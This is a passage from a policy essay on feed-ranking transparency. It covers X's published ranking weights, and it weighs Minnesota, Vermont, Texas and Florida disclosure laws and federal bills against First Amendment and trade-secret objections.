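The main obstacle is that producing a proof can take thousands of times as much computing as running the model. If each proof took one minute, a single machine would need about 28 hours to prove the scores of the 1,700 candidate posts in one refresh of one person's feed. X could realistically prove only a sample of scores. This might deter cheating if an auditor chose the sample and X could not predict it. X would also need to publish a new fingerprint each time it retrained the model.

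A valid proof would not show that the viewing history X fed into the model was accurate, that X had not discarded posts before scoring, or that the app displayed the results in order. Each of those steps would need its own proof or some other check. The proof also would not show that the model was fair, since a proof can be valid even if the model is biased. For now, an inspector with access to X's servers could probably check more of the system for less money, and the DSA already lets the Commission order such access.

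### Seeing and understanding

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold its owner to account. They also argue that disclosure can bury important facts in a mass of material, and that a system can change faster than anyone can study it. The leftover code from 2023 and the missed updates fit these descriptions.

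The reaction to the August weights is an even better example. People noticed that a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, and spread the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. They had the right numbers but applied them to actual reports and likes, not predicted ones. X corrected this in a note the next day, Antipov reports, and pointed out that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For a post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a chance of a report one thousandth as high, the sums are:

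- like: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- report: −234 × 0.00005 = −0.0117

For this viewer, the chance of a report lowers the post's score by less than half of what the chance of a like adds. A reader could not work this out from the weights without also knowing how common reports are.

Ananny and Crawford's argument is less convincing for ranking rules that people write by hand. Readers didn't need to understand machine learning to follow a rule that multiplied a paying author's score by 4, and a 48-hour age limit is just as clear. They could object to such a rule as soon as they saw it. But X has moved more of the ranking from these rules into trained models, as when it replaced the multiplier with an input to Navi. The code no longer shows how much the blue tick affects a post's ranking, so an auditor would have to test the model itself.

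## Disclosure laws and bills in the United States

X publishes its ranking code voluntarily. Florida and Texas made some disclosure about ranking compulsory in 2021, followed by Minnesota in 2024 and Vermont in 2025. Bills in Congress would add federal duties. These laws and bills differ widely in what they would make public. Minnesota requires platforms to publish the results of experiments, which Article 27 of the DSA does not. One of the federal bills would require little more than a notice that the feed is personalised.

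### Minnesota

Minnesota's law took effect on 1 July 2025. It applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state (Minnesota Statutes, 2024). Its main provision, section 325M.33, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires a platform to explain publicly how it assesses the quality of content and users' "expressed preferences", and how it weights these assessments "in relation to other signals". The clause does not cover the rest of the ranking formula, so a platform need not disclose how much a share counts compared with a click.

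The *Definitions* in Minnesota's statute describe an expressed preference as a considered and unambiguous indication of what someone wants. They exclude time spent on a post, comments and reshares, because people often react in these ways to posts they think are bad. The public explanation the statute requires should therefore show how much a feed relies on users' stated wishes and how much on what holds their attention. The European Commission alleges that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. In Minnesota, TikTok would presumably have to explain publicly how it weights that choice.

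Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the versions tested and how each affected people's viewing of posts that users call high or low quality, posts that match or conflict with their preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. The law counts only people in Minnesota as users. On a platform with 2 million users there, a test on one in 1,000 would involve about 2,000 users, enough to require a description. But a company that never measured these outcomes may have little to report, and the law does not clearly require it to start measuring them.

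The law also requires platforms to publish statistics on how heavily people use them, at eight points from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th. If the typical person spends 30 minutes a day on an app and the top 1 per cent spend more than six hours, an average would hardly reveal the heaviest users, but the percentiles would. Platforms must publish similar figures for notifications, including how many they send in each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

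Only Minnesota's attorney general can enforce these duties. Minnesota Statutes' *Enforcement Authority* (2025) expressly rules out private lawsuits over section 325M.33, so a Minnesotan who finds no explanation on a platform's website cannot sue.

Minnesota's governor signed an amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, on 26 May 2026. From 1 July 2027, platforms must also explain how they estimate account holders' ages. These estimates will affect ranking because the same act bans feeds based on personal information for children aged 15 or younger. After a new user has spent 25 hours on a platform within six months, the platform must treat that person as a child unless it is at least 80 per cent confident that they are 16 or older. After 50 hours, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Children and parents can sue over the banned feeds, but not over a missing explanation.

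A more ambitious bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), appeared in March 2026. It closely resembles the Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposals. As introduced, it would require platforms to

- list every recommender system, with each input and its source;
- sort the weights into four groups by their relative importance to the output;
- publish the goals and measures they use to evaluate the teams that design these systems;
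- keep some users exempt from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results every year and pay for an independent audit of them.

The Institute wants the complete table of weights disclosed, while the bill would require only the four groups, so a reader would not learn whether a reply counts for twice or ten times as much as a like. However, grouping by importance could stop readers from overrating a large weight on a rare action, as people did with X's weight for reports.

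The bill also covers advertisements, which Meta's notices for Instagram leave out. Any version the 2025–26 legislature did not pass would have to be reintroduced in 2027.

### Vermont

From 1 January 2027, section 2449e of the Vermont Statutes, part of the *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025), requires a business to publish the purpose of each recommendation system and the inputs the system uses. The business must also explain how it measures each input, how the input uses minors' personal data, how the input influences the recommendation and how the input is "weighed relative to the other inputs".

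This goes further than Article 27 of the DSA, which covers only the most significant criteria, and further than Minnesota's clause, since it covers the weighting of every input. It does not require platforms to disclose experiment results or entitle anyone to raw data inputs. A platform would have to state that it uses viewing history and how it measures viewing, but would not have to release the history itself.

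The duty in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) applies to social media and other companies that earn most of their revenue online, collect personal data and offer services that minors are reasonably likely to use. A service meets that last condition if at least 2 per cent of its audience are minors. Most large social media apps would therefore have to publish the notice, which adults could also read.

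From the same date, the act largely forbids companies from using a known minor's personal data to select or rank media, with exceptions such as when the minor has asked for a particular account or category. A 15-year-old's feed should then depend on few of the inputs in the notice, so the notice may even be more useful to adults.

Platforms could interpret the word "inputs" in more than one way. A company could treat its model's predictions as the inputs and publish their weights, or it could treat users' past behaviour as the inputs and argue that the model has no simple weight for each one. The attorney general, who enforces the act and can make rules under it, could settle this by requiring disclosure for both kinds of input.

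### Texas and Florida

The Texas law, House Bill 20, applies only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Chapter 120 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Social Media Platforms* (2021), requires them to publish "specific information" about how they target, promote and moderate content and how they use ranking algorithms. The information must be enough for users to make an informed choice about using the service.

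That standard could require a lot of disclosure or very little. A platform that gives replies a high weight should have to disclose it if people need to know that a feed rewards arguments in order to choose sensibly. But a company could plausibly argue that a list of signals is enough, since the statute never mentions weights. Platforms must also report twice a year how often they demoted content for breaking each of their rules. These figures exclude posts that ranked low for other reasons. The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance and can recover legal costs, but the chapter sets no fines.

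Florida's Senate Bill 7072 deals more with how platforms treat people who post. The Florida Statutes section *Unlawful acts and practices by social media platforms* (2021) requires platforms to publish their standards for removing users and limiting their reach. Users can also ask how many people saw their posts. The photographer from the earlier example could learn that 300 people saw her picture, but not how often the software ranked it too low or dropped it early.

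Platforms must also sort their ranking algorithms into categories, tell users about them once a year and let users opt out in favour of a chronological feed. They do not have to publish signals or weights. State investigators can subpoena any algorithm related to a suspected violation, and the law keeps trade secrets in the investigators' files confidential. That protection was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless the legislature renewed it.

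A separate provision in the Florida Statutes requires search engines to describe the "main parameters" of their rankings and the relative importance of each parameter, much as EU law does. The Florida provision does not apply to feeds.

The trade group NetChoice has challenged both the Texas and Florida laws on free-speech grounds.

| | Minnesota, in force | Minnesota SF 4380, bill | Vermont, from 2027 | Texas HB 20 | Florida SB 7072 |
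|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Quality and preference assessments | Every input and its source | Every input and how it is measured | General account of ranking | Categories of algorithm |
| Weights | Those assessments against other signals | Four groups by importance | Each input against the others | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Raw data inputs | No, but usage percentiles | No | No | No | No, but view counts on request |
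| Experiments | Tests on 1,000 or more users | Yearly long-term comparison | No | No | No |
| Recipient | Public | Public | Public | Public | Public, users and state investigators |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and users | Attorney general | Attorney general, by court order | State, and users for a few duties |

### The two posts under Vermont and Minnesota law

In the earlier example, a like is worth 1 and a reply 5, and post B scores 0.19 and post A scores 0.15. Suppose the platform tells people in Vermont that it predicts likes and replies from their past behaviour, and that a reply counts five times as much as a like. A user would understand why posts that start arguments rank high, but she could not tell whether A or B would come first in her feed without knowing her predicted chances of liking and replying to each.

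If the platform disclosed only that replies count for more than likes, its notice would be as inconclusive as a similar one under Article 27. Vermont's clause will be much more useful if the attorney general interprets "weighed relative to" as requiring numbers or at least ranges.

Minnesota's ranking clause could reveal less. Its definition of an expressed preference excludes comments, which include replies, but does not list likes among the excluded actions, so a like might count. If it does, the platform must explain how it weights likes against replies. Otherwise, a platform that doesn't assess quality either could truthfully state in its notice that its feed assesses neither quality nor expressed preferences. Readers might find that admission more troubling than any number, but they would learn nothing about the weight given to replies.

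The experiment clause might fill the gap. Suppose the platform had tested reply weights of 5 and 1 on several thousand Minnesotans, and the people given the weight of 5 saw 12 per cent more posts they described as low quality. The platform would have to describe both versions and publish the result. Readers would then know how the higher weight affects people's feeds, which Vermont's notice would not show. If the platform had never run such a test, readers would learn nothing from this clause.

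### Bills in Congress

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act has made the most progress of the federal bills about ranking. The 2021 version, which JD Supra quotes, calls a ranking system "opaque" if it relies "in whole or in part, on user-specific data". An "input-transparent" system uses such data only if users provided it for that purpose, as they do with a search term. Platforms with an opaque system would have to tell users about it and let them switch to an input-transparent one.

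These labels have little to do with secrecy. A platform could publish its code, weights and trained model, and its feed would still count as opaque under the bill if it used viewing histories, while a secret formula that showed everyone the same videos would count as input-transparent. In practice, the bill is closer to Article 38 of the DSA, which requires an option without profiling, than to Article 27, which requires an explanation. In the two-post example, users would learn that the platform had used their personal data but not that replies mattered.

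A 2024 version of the filter bubble transparency bill was part of an earlier Kids Online Safety Act, which AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Title II (Filter Bubble Transparency)* (2024) lists as defunct. On 5 August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a new version, again as part of the Kids Online Safety Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the new version and could seek penalties for knowing violations, according to *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026), from the office of the bill's sponsor, Republican senator John Thune.

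The vote sent the package to the full Senate, but lawmakers still had to resolve their differences with the House of Representatives, as Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The House had passed its own package, the KIDS Act (unrelated to the European Commission's proposal of the same name), on 29 June. The disclosure section of the text the House voted on, the U.S. Congress's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), covers safety settings and parental tools, not how a feed ranks posts. Platforms would publish the number of minors using them and the time those minors spend. An auditor would describe how a platform evaluates features such as recommendation systems, but the platform could leave that part out of its public report.

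Another House bill, introduced in November 2025, would require more explanation, but only for people under 18. The U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025) would make platforms describe the inputs and parameters essential to their recommendations. They would also have to name any quantity the system is designed to maximise, such as time spent, and describe its relative importance in general terms. Minors would get an input-transparent feed by default. A subcommittee forwarded the bill by voice vote on 11 December 2025, according to Open States' page on the *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025).

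Two clauses could weaken this bill. Platforms would not have to disclose confidential business information, which might include almost all the important details of how they rank content. The bill would also override state laws that cover the same requirements, which might displace at least part of Vermont's notice. The KIDS Act, by contrast, would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in place, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

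The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is the only one of these bills that would give outsiders access to platforms' own data. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* traces it from a 2021 draft to its 2023 reintroduction. Under the 2023 version, researchers would apply through the National Science Foundation, and the FTC would develop the privacy rules. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the latest version on 1 December 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Congress, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). This version would also require companies to disclose publicly how their algorithms personalise feeds, JNS reports in *Sens. Cassidy, Coons introduce bill on social-media transparency*. According to PolicyRisk, it would also protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits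 by platforms when they collect public information responsibly.

The Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act was first introduced in Congress in 2021 as H.R. 3611. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Doris Matsui reintroduced it in 2023. It would have banned discriminatory algorithms and required platforms to tell users in plain language what personal information their algorithms used and how they weighed it. Platforms would also have had to keep more detailed records for the FTC. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

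| | Filter Bubble Transparency Act | Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act | Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and weights | Notice that ranking uses personal data | Essential inputs; general importance of what the system maximises | How algorithms personalise feeds | Personal information used and how the system weighs it |
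| Raw data and experiments | No | No | Approved researchers can request platform data | Records for the FTC |
| Recipient | Users | Minors | Public and researchers | Users and the FTC |
| Enforcement | FTC | FTC | FTC | FTC |
| Stage reached | Senate committee approval, August 2026 | Subcommittee approval, December 2025 | Introduced in the Senate, December 2025 | Lapsed, January 2025 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse too.

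Another proposal would regulate ranking without requiring companies to publish anything. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) describes a duty to take reasonable care that recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable injury or death. Victims could sue in federal court. Courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, so these lawsuits might still reveal information, but only after someone had been hurt.

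### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that companies know more about the harm their feeds do than they admit. Ravi Iyer, a former research manager at Facebook, helped design Minnesota's law and defended it in The Boston Globe's *The surgeon general has new social media guidelines*. In four years at Facebook, he helped produce dozens of internal reports on the feed. He writes that the company found evidence that optimising for engagement often exposed people to more harassment and misinformation, but kept optimising for it to compete with TikTok. He expects the published data to let officials compare how well platforms protect people. Coons makes a similar case for researcher access, saying "We cannot let Big Tech grade its own homework" in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026).

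Iyer's account is a good reason to require companies to disclose experiment results, because the reports it describes contain evidence that a list of signals leaves out. It gives less support to a bill like Thune's, which would not require companies to disclose what they had found.

The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, criticized an early draft of the Minnesota law in *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*. It objected that the draft would compel speech and left terms such as "low quality content" undefined, and it predicted a "confusing compliance landscape" that would hold back innovation. Many of its complaints concerned rules outside the disclosure section, such as daily limits on use and a compulsory ranking system.

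The complaint about vagueness is still partly valid because the enacted law does not define quality either. One platform might measure it with surveys and another with a model that detects spam, which would make it hard to draw the comparisons Iyer hopes for. Vagueness is less serious in a disclosure law than in a ban, since each platform can explain its own measure. Florida's wording is a bigger problem because it defines a shadow ban as including any action, by a person or an algorithm, that limits a post's exposure. Read literally, that could cover ordinary ranking. A platform would then have to send users a written explanation for almost every post within seven days, and users who received none could claim up to $100,000 each.

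The cost of disclosure depends on what a platform must publish and who can sue. Companies already have the results of their experiments, so the main expense is describing them. But large platforms test changes constantly, and Minnesota's low threshold could require a list too long for anyone to read. The law also applies to fairly small platforms, while Article 27 exempts most small firms. Penalties could cost far more than compliance. SF 4380 would entitle users to at least $5,000 each per violation, so one faulty notice could in theory cost a platform with a million users in Minnesota $5 billion. A company facing that risk would probably have lawyers write the notice, which would make it hard for most users to read.

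## The free-speech objection to compelled disclosure

NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, has sued Florida, Texas and Minnesota over their social media laws. It relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops governments from restricting speech and, in most cases, from forcing people or companies to speak. Its case against compelled disclosure runs roughly as follows:

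1. Choosing and ordering posts is editorial judgment, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page.
2. The First Amendment protects editorial judgment.
3. A law that makes a platform explain its ranking forces it to speak, and gives officials a way to press it to rank differently.
4. Such a law must therefore pass a demanding test, which it will usually fail.

The second premise, that the First Amendment protects editorial control, is the best supported. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in any newspaper that had attacked them, because the law interfered with editors' control of their pages. It is much less certain that a feed resembles a newspaper, or that making a company describe its feed resembles making it change the feed.

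### Whether ranking is editorial judgment

The Supreme Court considered the first premise in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restrict how platforms remove, demote and label posts. The majority wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their content standards to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. But it did not address feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately questioned whether the protection extends to an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

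Most feeds, including Instagram's, combine content standards with predictions of what each user will do. Two federal trial courts took different views of such feeds within two months of each other in 2026.

In its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block a state law that bars personalised feeds for children without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and YouTube, which had asked for the injunctions, each claimed that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". The court replied that a predictive model determines what "this" is, so the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests rather than an expression of the company's opinions. A ban on hate speech does express an opinion, but the court considered moderation a separate step that the law did not affect.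 An Illinois lawsuit against TikTok has also survived the company's argument that its recommendations are protected speech, according to the JOLT Digest.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida disagreed in its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the latest ruling in the Florida case. The court reasoned that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation," even if users' habits determine most of the ranking, because people write the content standards and build the algorithms that apply them. It added that a platform that mainly shows users whatever keeps them engaged might be subject to regulation that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

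The Florida court's account is closer to how feeds work than the California court's. Platforms often demote a borderline post by lowering the same score that predicts whether people will like it, so moderation and personalisation are harder to separate than the California court supposed. The California court's reasoning is more persuasive for weights that software tunes to increase visits than for weights that people chose for a reason. Facebook, for example, presented its 2018 formula as a way to favour meaningful conversation, which is at least an opinion about what deserves attention.

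A court would need evidence to tell these cases apart. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected much of NetChoice's challenge to the same California law. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the court did so because NetChoice had not shown how each company's feed works or what it expresses. To block a disclosure law, a platform may therefore have to explain its ranking to a judge, although it can ask the judge to seal the details.

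Whether feeds are speech matters less for disclosure laws than for laws that restrict ranking, because a written notice is speech whatever it describes. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to block the state's limits on personalised feeds but blocked a disclosure requirement in the same act. A court that regards ranking as protected speech may still uphold a duty to describe it under a lenient enough test.

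### Three tests for compelled speech

In *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes the tests that courts use.

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates a message | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law regulates commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
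| *Zauderer* | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information about the speaker's own goods or services | A reasonable link to a sufficient interest, and no undue burden |

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, and few laws survive it. A more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because he had little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact from potential clients.

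*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. It also rejected a different notice for unlicensed centres as unjustified and unduly burdensome.

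A notice about ranking describes the platform's own service, so it avoids the first problem in *NIFLA*. Whether it is uncontroversial depends on whether courts consider the subject of the notice or only the statement it makes. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered only the statement when it addressed moderation policies. It said the policies may be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". By the same reasoning, an accurate statement that a platform counts a reply as five likes would be uncontroversial, even if people disagreed with that weighting.

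A court may first have to decide whether the notice is commercial speech, and the Congressional Research Service finds that courts approach this differently. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, reasoned that users trade their data for access to a platform, so information about the terms of that trade is commercial. A Colorado court looked instead at the required message, which concerned the effects of social media on young people's brains, and applied strict scrutiny. A list of ranking signals would probably count as commercial speech under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, but it might not under the Colorado court's, because it does more than propose a sale.

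### Florida and Texas

In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit applied *Zauderer* to Florida's disclosure rules and reached different conclusions about different rules. It found that Florida could probably require platforms to publish their standards, announce changes to them and tell users how many people had viewed their posts. It considered this information factual and useful to customers, and thought that requiring it was unlikely to discourage the platforms from speaking.

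The requirement that platforms send a detailed explanation to each user whose post they restricted failed even the lenient test. Platforms remove millions of posts a day, and the court feared that inadequate explanations could cost them billions of dollars in damages. The court also found that requiring platforms to let users opt out of ranking, and to notify them of that option every year, was probably unconstitutional.

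The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about a similar duty in Texas. According to the summary of *Moody*, it found no undue burden because platforms only had to "scale up" a complaints process they already had. Experience in Europe since then gives this view some support, because Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give reasons for individual restrictions on a similar scale. But Florida's law, unlike the DSA, gives each dissatisfied user a claim to $100,000, and that threat was central to the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning.

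The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in 2024. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than its use against a particular company, and neither appeals court had properly compared the laws' lawful and unlawful uses. The justices nevertheless cited *Zauderer* and told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression" (*Moody*). Just Security interprets this as a more deferential standard for factual disclosures. The Court had agreed to review only the rules on moderation and individual explanations, so it did not rule on general duties to describe how a platform works.

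The Florida case is now going to trial. On 18 June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial because they still disputed relevant facts. Until the trial ends, both sides are following the order that the Eleventh Circuit narrowed in 2022, which leaves in force the three duties that court approved and blocks the requirement to give individual explanations. NetChoice did not request judgment on its free-speech claim against the duty to publish standards, which suggests that it considers this claim one of its weaker ones.

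The Texas case is back before a trial court in Austin. NetChoice and CCIA, another technology trade group, contest the Texas rules on complaints, notices of removal and appeals in their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The sections they list do not include section 120.051, which requires platforms to publish information about their ranking algorithms, so they appear to have stopped challenging the part of the Texas law closest to a right to know.

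### California's reports on hate speech

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the platforms' best precedent. California required social media companies to send the state reports on their terms of service, including their policies on content such as hate speech, disinformation and harassment. X sued. The trial court treated the reports as commercial speech because terms of service tell potential customers about a product.

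The Ninth Circuit reversed this. It held that when a company reports how it defines hate speech, it also reveals whether it thinks the category "should be defined and proscribed", which is an opinion on a public controversy. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirement would probably fail. It suggested that customers would still learn enough if companies had to disclose whether they moderated a category but not how they defined it. California settled with X in February 2025 and gave up the requirement to report on these categories.

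The ruling is a serious obstacle to some disclosure duties, but it does not rule out all of them. The Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's existing policies from its "opinions about and reasons for" them. The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in a case about New York's law on hateful conduct. It would apply *Zauderer* if the law only required platforms to describe whatever policy they had, but a stricter test if they had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. It asked New York's highest court what the law meant, and that court chose the first reading.

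### The Minnesota suit

NetChoice sued over Minnesota's disclosure law on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect. The case went to Judge Nancy Brasel in the federal court for Minnesota (Law360, *NetChoice v. Ellison*, 2025).

According to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, NetChoice argues in its complaint that Minnesota can no more demand platforms' algorithms than it could make a newspaper "reveal its editorial decision-making process". NetChoice also objects that the phrase "quality of content" is too vague, and that the law demands data from outside Minnesota and takes trade secrets without compensation.

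The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, answered that companies had tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025). This is a good argument for publishing experiment results but a weaker one for the clause on quality, which concerns how a platform judges posts rather than what its tests did to people.

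NetChoice (2025) still listed the case as "Complaint Filed" in July 2026, with no ruling in its timeline. In April 2026, NetChoice filed a second suit, also called *NetChoice v. Ellison*, against a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. In *Free Speech Online in Minnesota Doesn't Need Government Censorship Labels* (2026), the group objects to having to repeat the state's message. That law was on hold by 1 July 2026, according to *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (Hoggard, 2026). A decision against the labels would not settle the earlier case, because a platform that publishes its own test results is not repeating the state's words.

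### Disclosure as a form of pressure

As part of its third premise, NetChoice also predicts that officials will use the Minnesota law as a "backdoor" for influencing what platforms promote (NetChoice). The legal scholar Daphne Keller makes the argument more carefully in a paper whose abstract appeared on Election Law Blog. She warns that transparency laws could let governments quietly reshape platforms' policies and so gain control over what ordinary people say online.

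The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida found evidence of such motives in remarks by the governor and legislators, which it said showed "rather clearly" that they meant Florida's law to counter a supposed liberal bias. An attorney general with the same aim could enforce a vague disclosure rule selectively, accepting a thin explanation from one platform and suing another over a similar one. The second platform might then change its ranking to avoid another lawsuit, even though no official had ordered it to.

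This risk depends on how much discretion a law gives its enforcer. An official who dislikes a platform can more easily dispute whether it adequately explained "quality" than whether it published a number. Jane Kirtley, a media law professor, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that courts have struck down vague laws because people censor themselves when they can't tell what a law forbids. The objection is therefore stronger against Minnesota's clause on quality than against its duty to publish how many notifications users receive.

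Public pressure is different from government pressure. If users leave after learning that a feed promotes arguments, the platform may give replies less weight in its ranking, but no government has made it do so. A free-speech argument against that result would protect companies from informed customers as well as from officials.

### What users are entitled to hear

Sun answers the objection by arguing that American law should do more for social media audiences, who struggle to find reliable information when algorithms amplify some posts and suppress others. So far, the law has concentrated on letting speakers express themselves.

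Sun's argument from the audience's interest is not enough on its own, because the First Amendment protects people who want to receive speech from a willing speaker but does not usually let them force an unwilling one to talk. A newspaper's readers, for example, have an interest in knowing why an editor dropped a story, but that does not usually entitle them to an explanation. The argument is stronger under *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court justified its lenient test partly by the value of commercial information to the people who receive it. If a ranking notice is commercial speech, the audience's interest already counts in favour of requiring it.

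A second reply is that describing a mechanism differs from defending a viewpoint. The law in *Tornillo* changed what readers found in the newspaper. A platform that discloses that its ranking gives replies a weight of 5 can keep that weight and show exactly the same posts. Publishing the number also doesn't commit the platform to an opinion on any subject. EPIC argues that companies often offer no evidence when they compare feeds to newspapers or claim that transparency forces them to discuss controversial topics.

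The distinction has limits. Some ranking rules express a viewpoint, such as a demotion for posts that the company considers hateful, and a complete list would include them. The reasons for a rule are also closer to opinion than the rule itself, so an American state that copied the duty to give reasons in Article 27 of the DSA would invite a challenge based on the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Requiring only the weights might be safer, although reasons would often help users more.

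### Which duties would probably survive

No appeals court has ruled on a duty to publish a feed's weights or experiments, so the ratings below are predictions based on the cases above.

| Duty | Prospects | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| List of signals | Good | A court may not treat the notice as commercial speech |
| Weights | Fairly good | Frequent updates, or numbers that mislead |
| Experiment results | Fairly good | Too many tests to describe |
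| The platform's own measure of quality | Uncertain | Vagueness, and forced opinions |
| Report using the state's definition of quality | Poor | Strict scrutiny |
| Individual explanation of every low ranking | Poor | Volume and penalties |

A list of ranking signals resembles the published standards that the Eleventh Circuit approved. It is factual, cheap to produce and already public on some platforms. Meta, for instance, publishes one for Instagram, so it would have trouble arguing that publishing it is an undue burden.

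Weights are facts too, but *Zauderer* covers only statements that are true and not misleading. A table of weights alone can mislead, as the confusion over X's weight for reports showed. A legislature could reduce this problem by also requiring platforms to disclose the average contribution of each term to a post's score. It should not require a new notice whenever a weight changes, because some platforms adjust their weights often. Requiring a dated table every three months would be easier to defend.

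The closest precedent for disclosing experiment results is the disclosure of view counts, which the Eleventh Circuit approved, since both describe what a platform's software did. Minnesota's low threshold could still make the duty burdensome, but raising it or letting platforms summarize minor tests would reduce the burden. Judges would also want to know who decided what counts as low quality, because a platform that asks users and reports their answers is disclosing a fact about those users.

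The clause on quality could survive if it requires platforms only to describe what their systems measure, if anything. A platform could then reply that it ranks posts lower when a model predicts users will hide them, or that it does not measure quality. If the clause requires platforms to say which speech is good, it will probably fail, as California's reporting requirement did. Minnesota's courts could settle the meaning, as New York's highest court did.

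A duty to explain individual decisions is least likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it covers ordinary ranking, because a platform makes far more ranking decisions than removals. The duty would have a better chance if it required explanations only for serious restrictions and only on request, without large damages for each mistake.

### How European law balances the interests

In compelled-speech cases, European courts ask whether a duty limits the company's rights more than its purpose justifies, rather than applying these three tests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a company's expression and its freedom to run a business, but it also protects people's freedom to receive information. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Meta, it counted users' freedom to gather information as a reason to enforce the DSA.

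The difference is clearest for Article 34 of the DSA, which makes the largest platforms assess the harm their ranking may do to society. California similarly tried to require companies to report whether their products could expose children to harmful content. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit held that this forced companies to give opinions about harmful speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

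## The trade-secret objection

A platform can also object that publishing its ranking method would destroy valuable property. NetChoice makes this claim alongside its free-speech claim against Minnesota's disclosure law. Platforms usually treat the method as a trade secret because other kinds of intellectual property are poorly suited to ranking software. As Sun explains, a US patent typically takes about two years to obtain, and platforms update their algorithms far more often. Copyright protects the text of source code, but a competitor can write different code that does the same job. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as it stays secret.

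### Which parts of a feed qualify

American law, mainly the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and EU Directive 2016/943 set three very similar conditions:

- **Secrecy:** people who work with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it by honest means.
- **Commercial value from secrecy:** the information is worth something because competitors lack it.
- **Reasonable protection:** the holder takes sensible steps to keep it secret.

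Neither law stops a competitor from discovering the same thing independently or working it out from the finished product.

| | Secrecy | Commercial value from secrecy | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Lost for published categories, but not for a detailed internal list | Low for common signals such as likes, higher for unusual ones | Ends for whatever the company publishes |
| Weights | Intact at Instagram, lost for the values X has released | Moderate, and short-lived if the weights change often | Instagram's engineers printed their formula without the weights |
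| Source code | Intact on most platforms, largely lost at X | High | Access limits and staff confidentiality agreements would normally be enough |
| Trained models | Intact, even at X | High | Companies can keep the files on their own servers |
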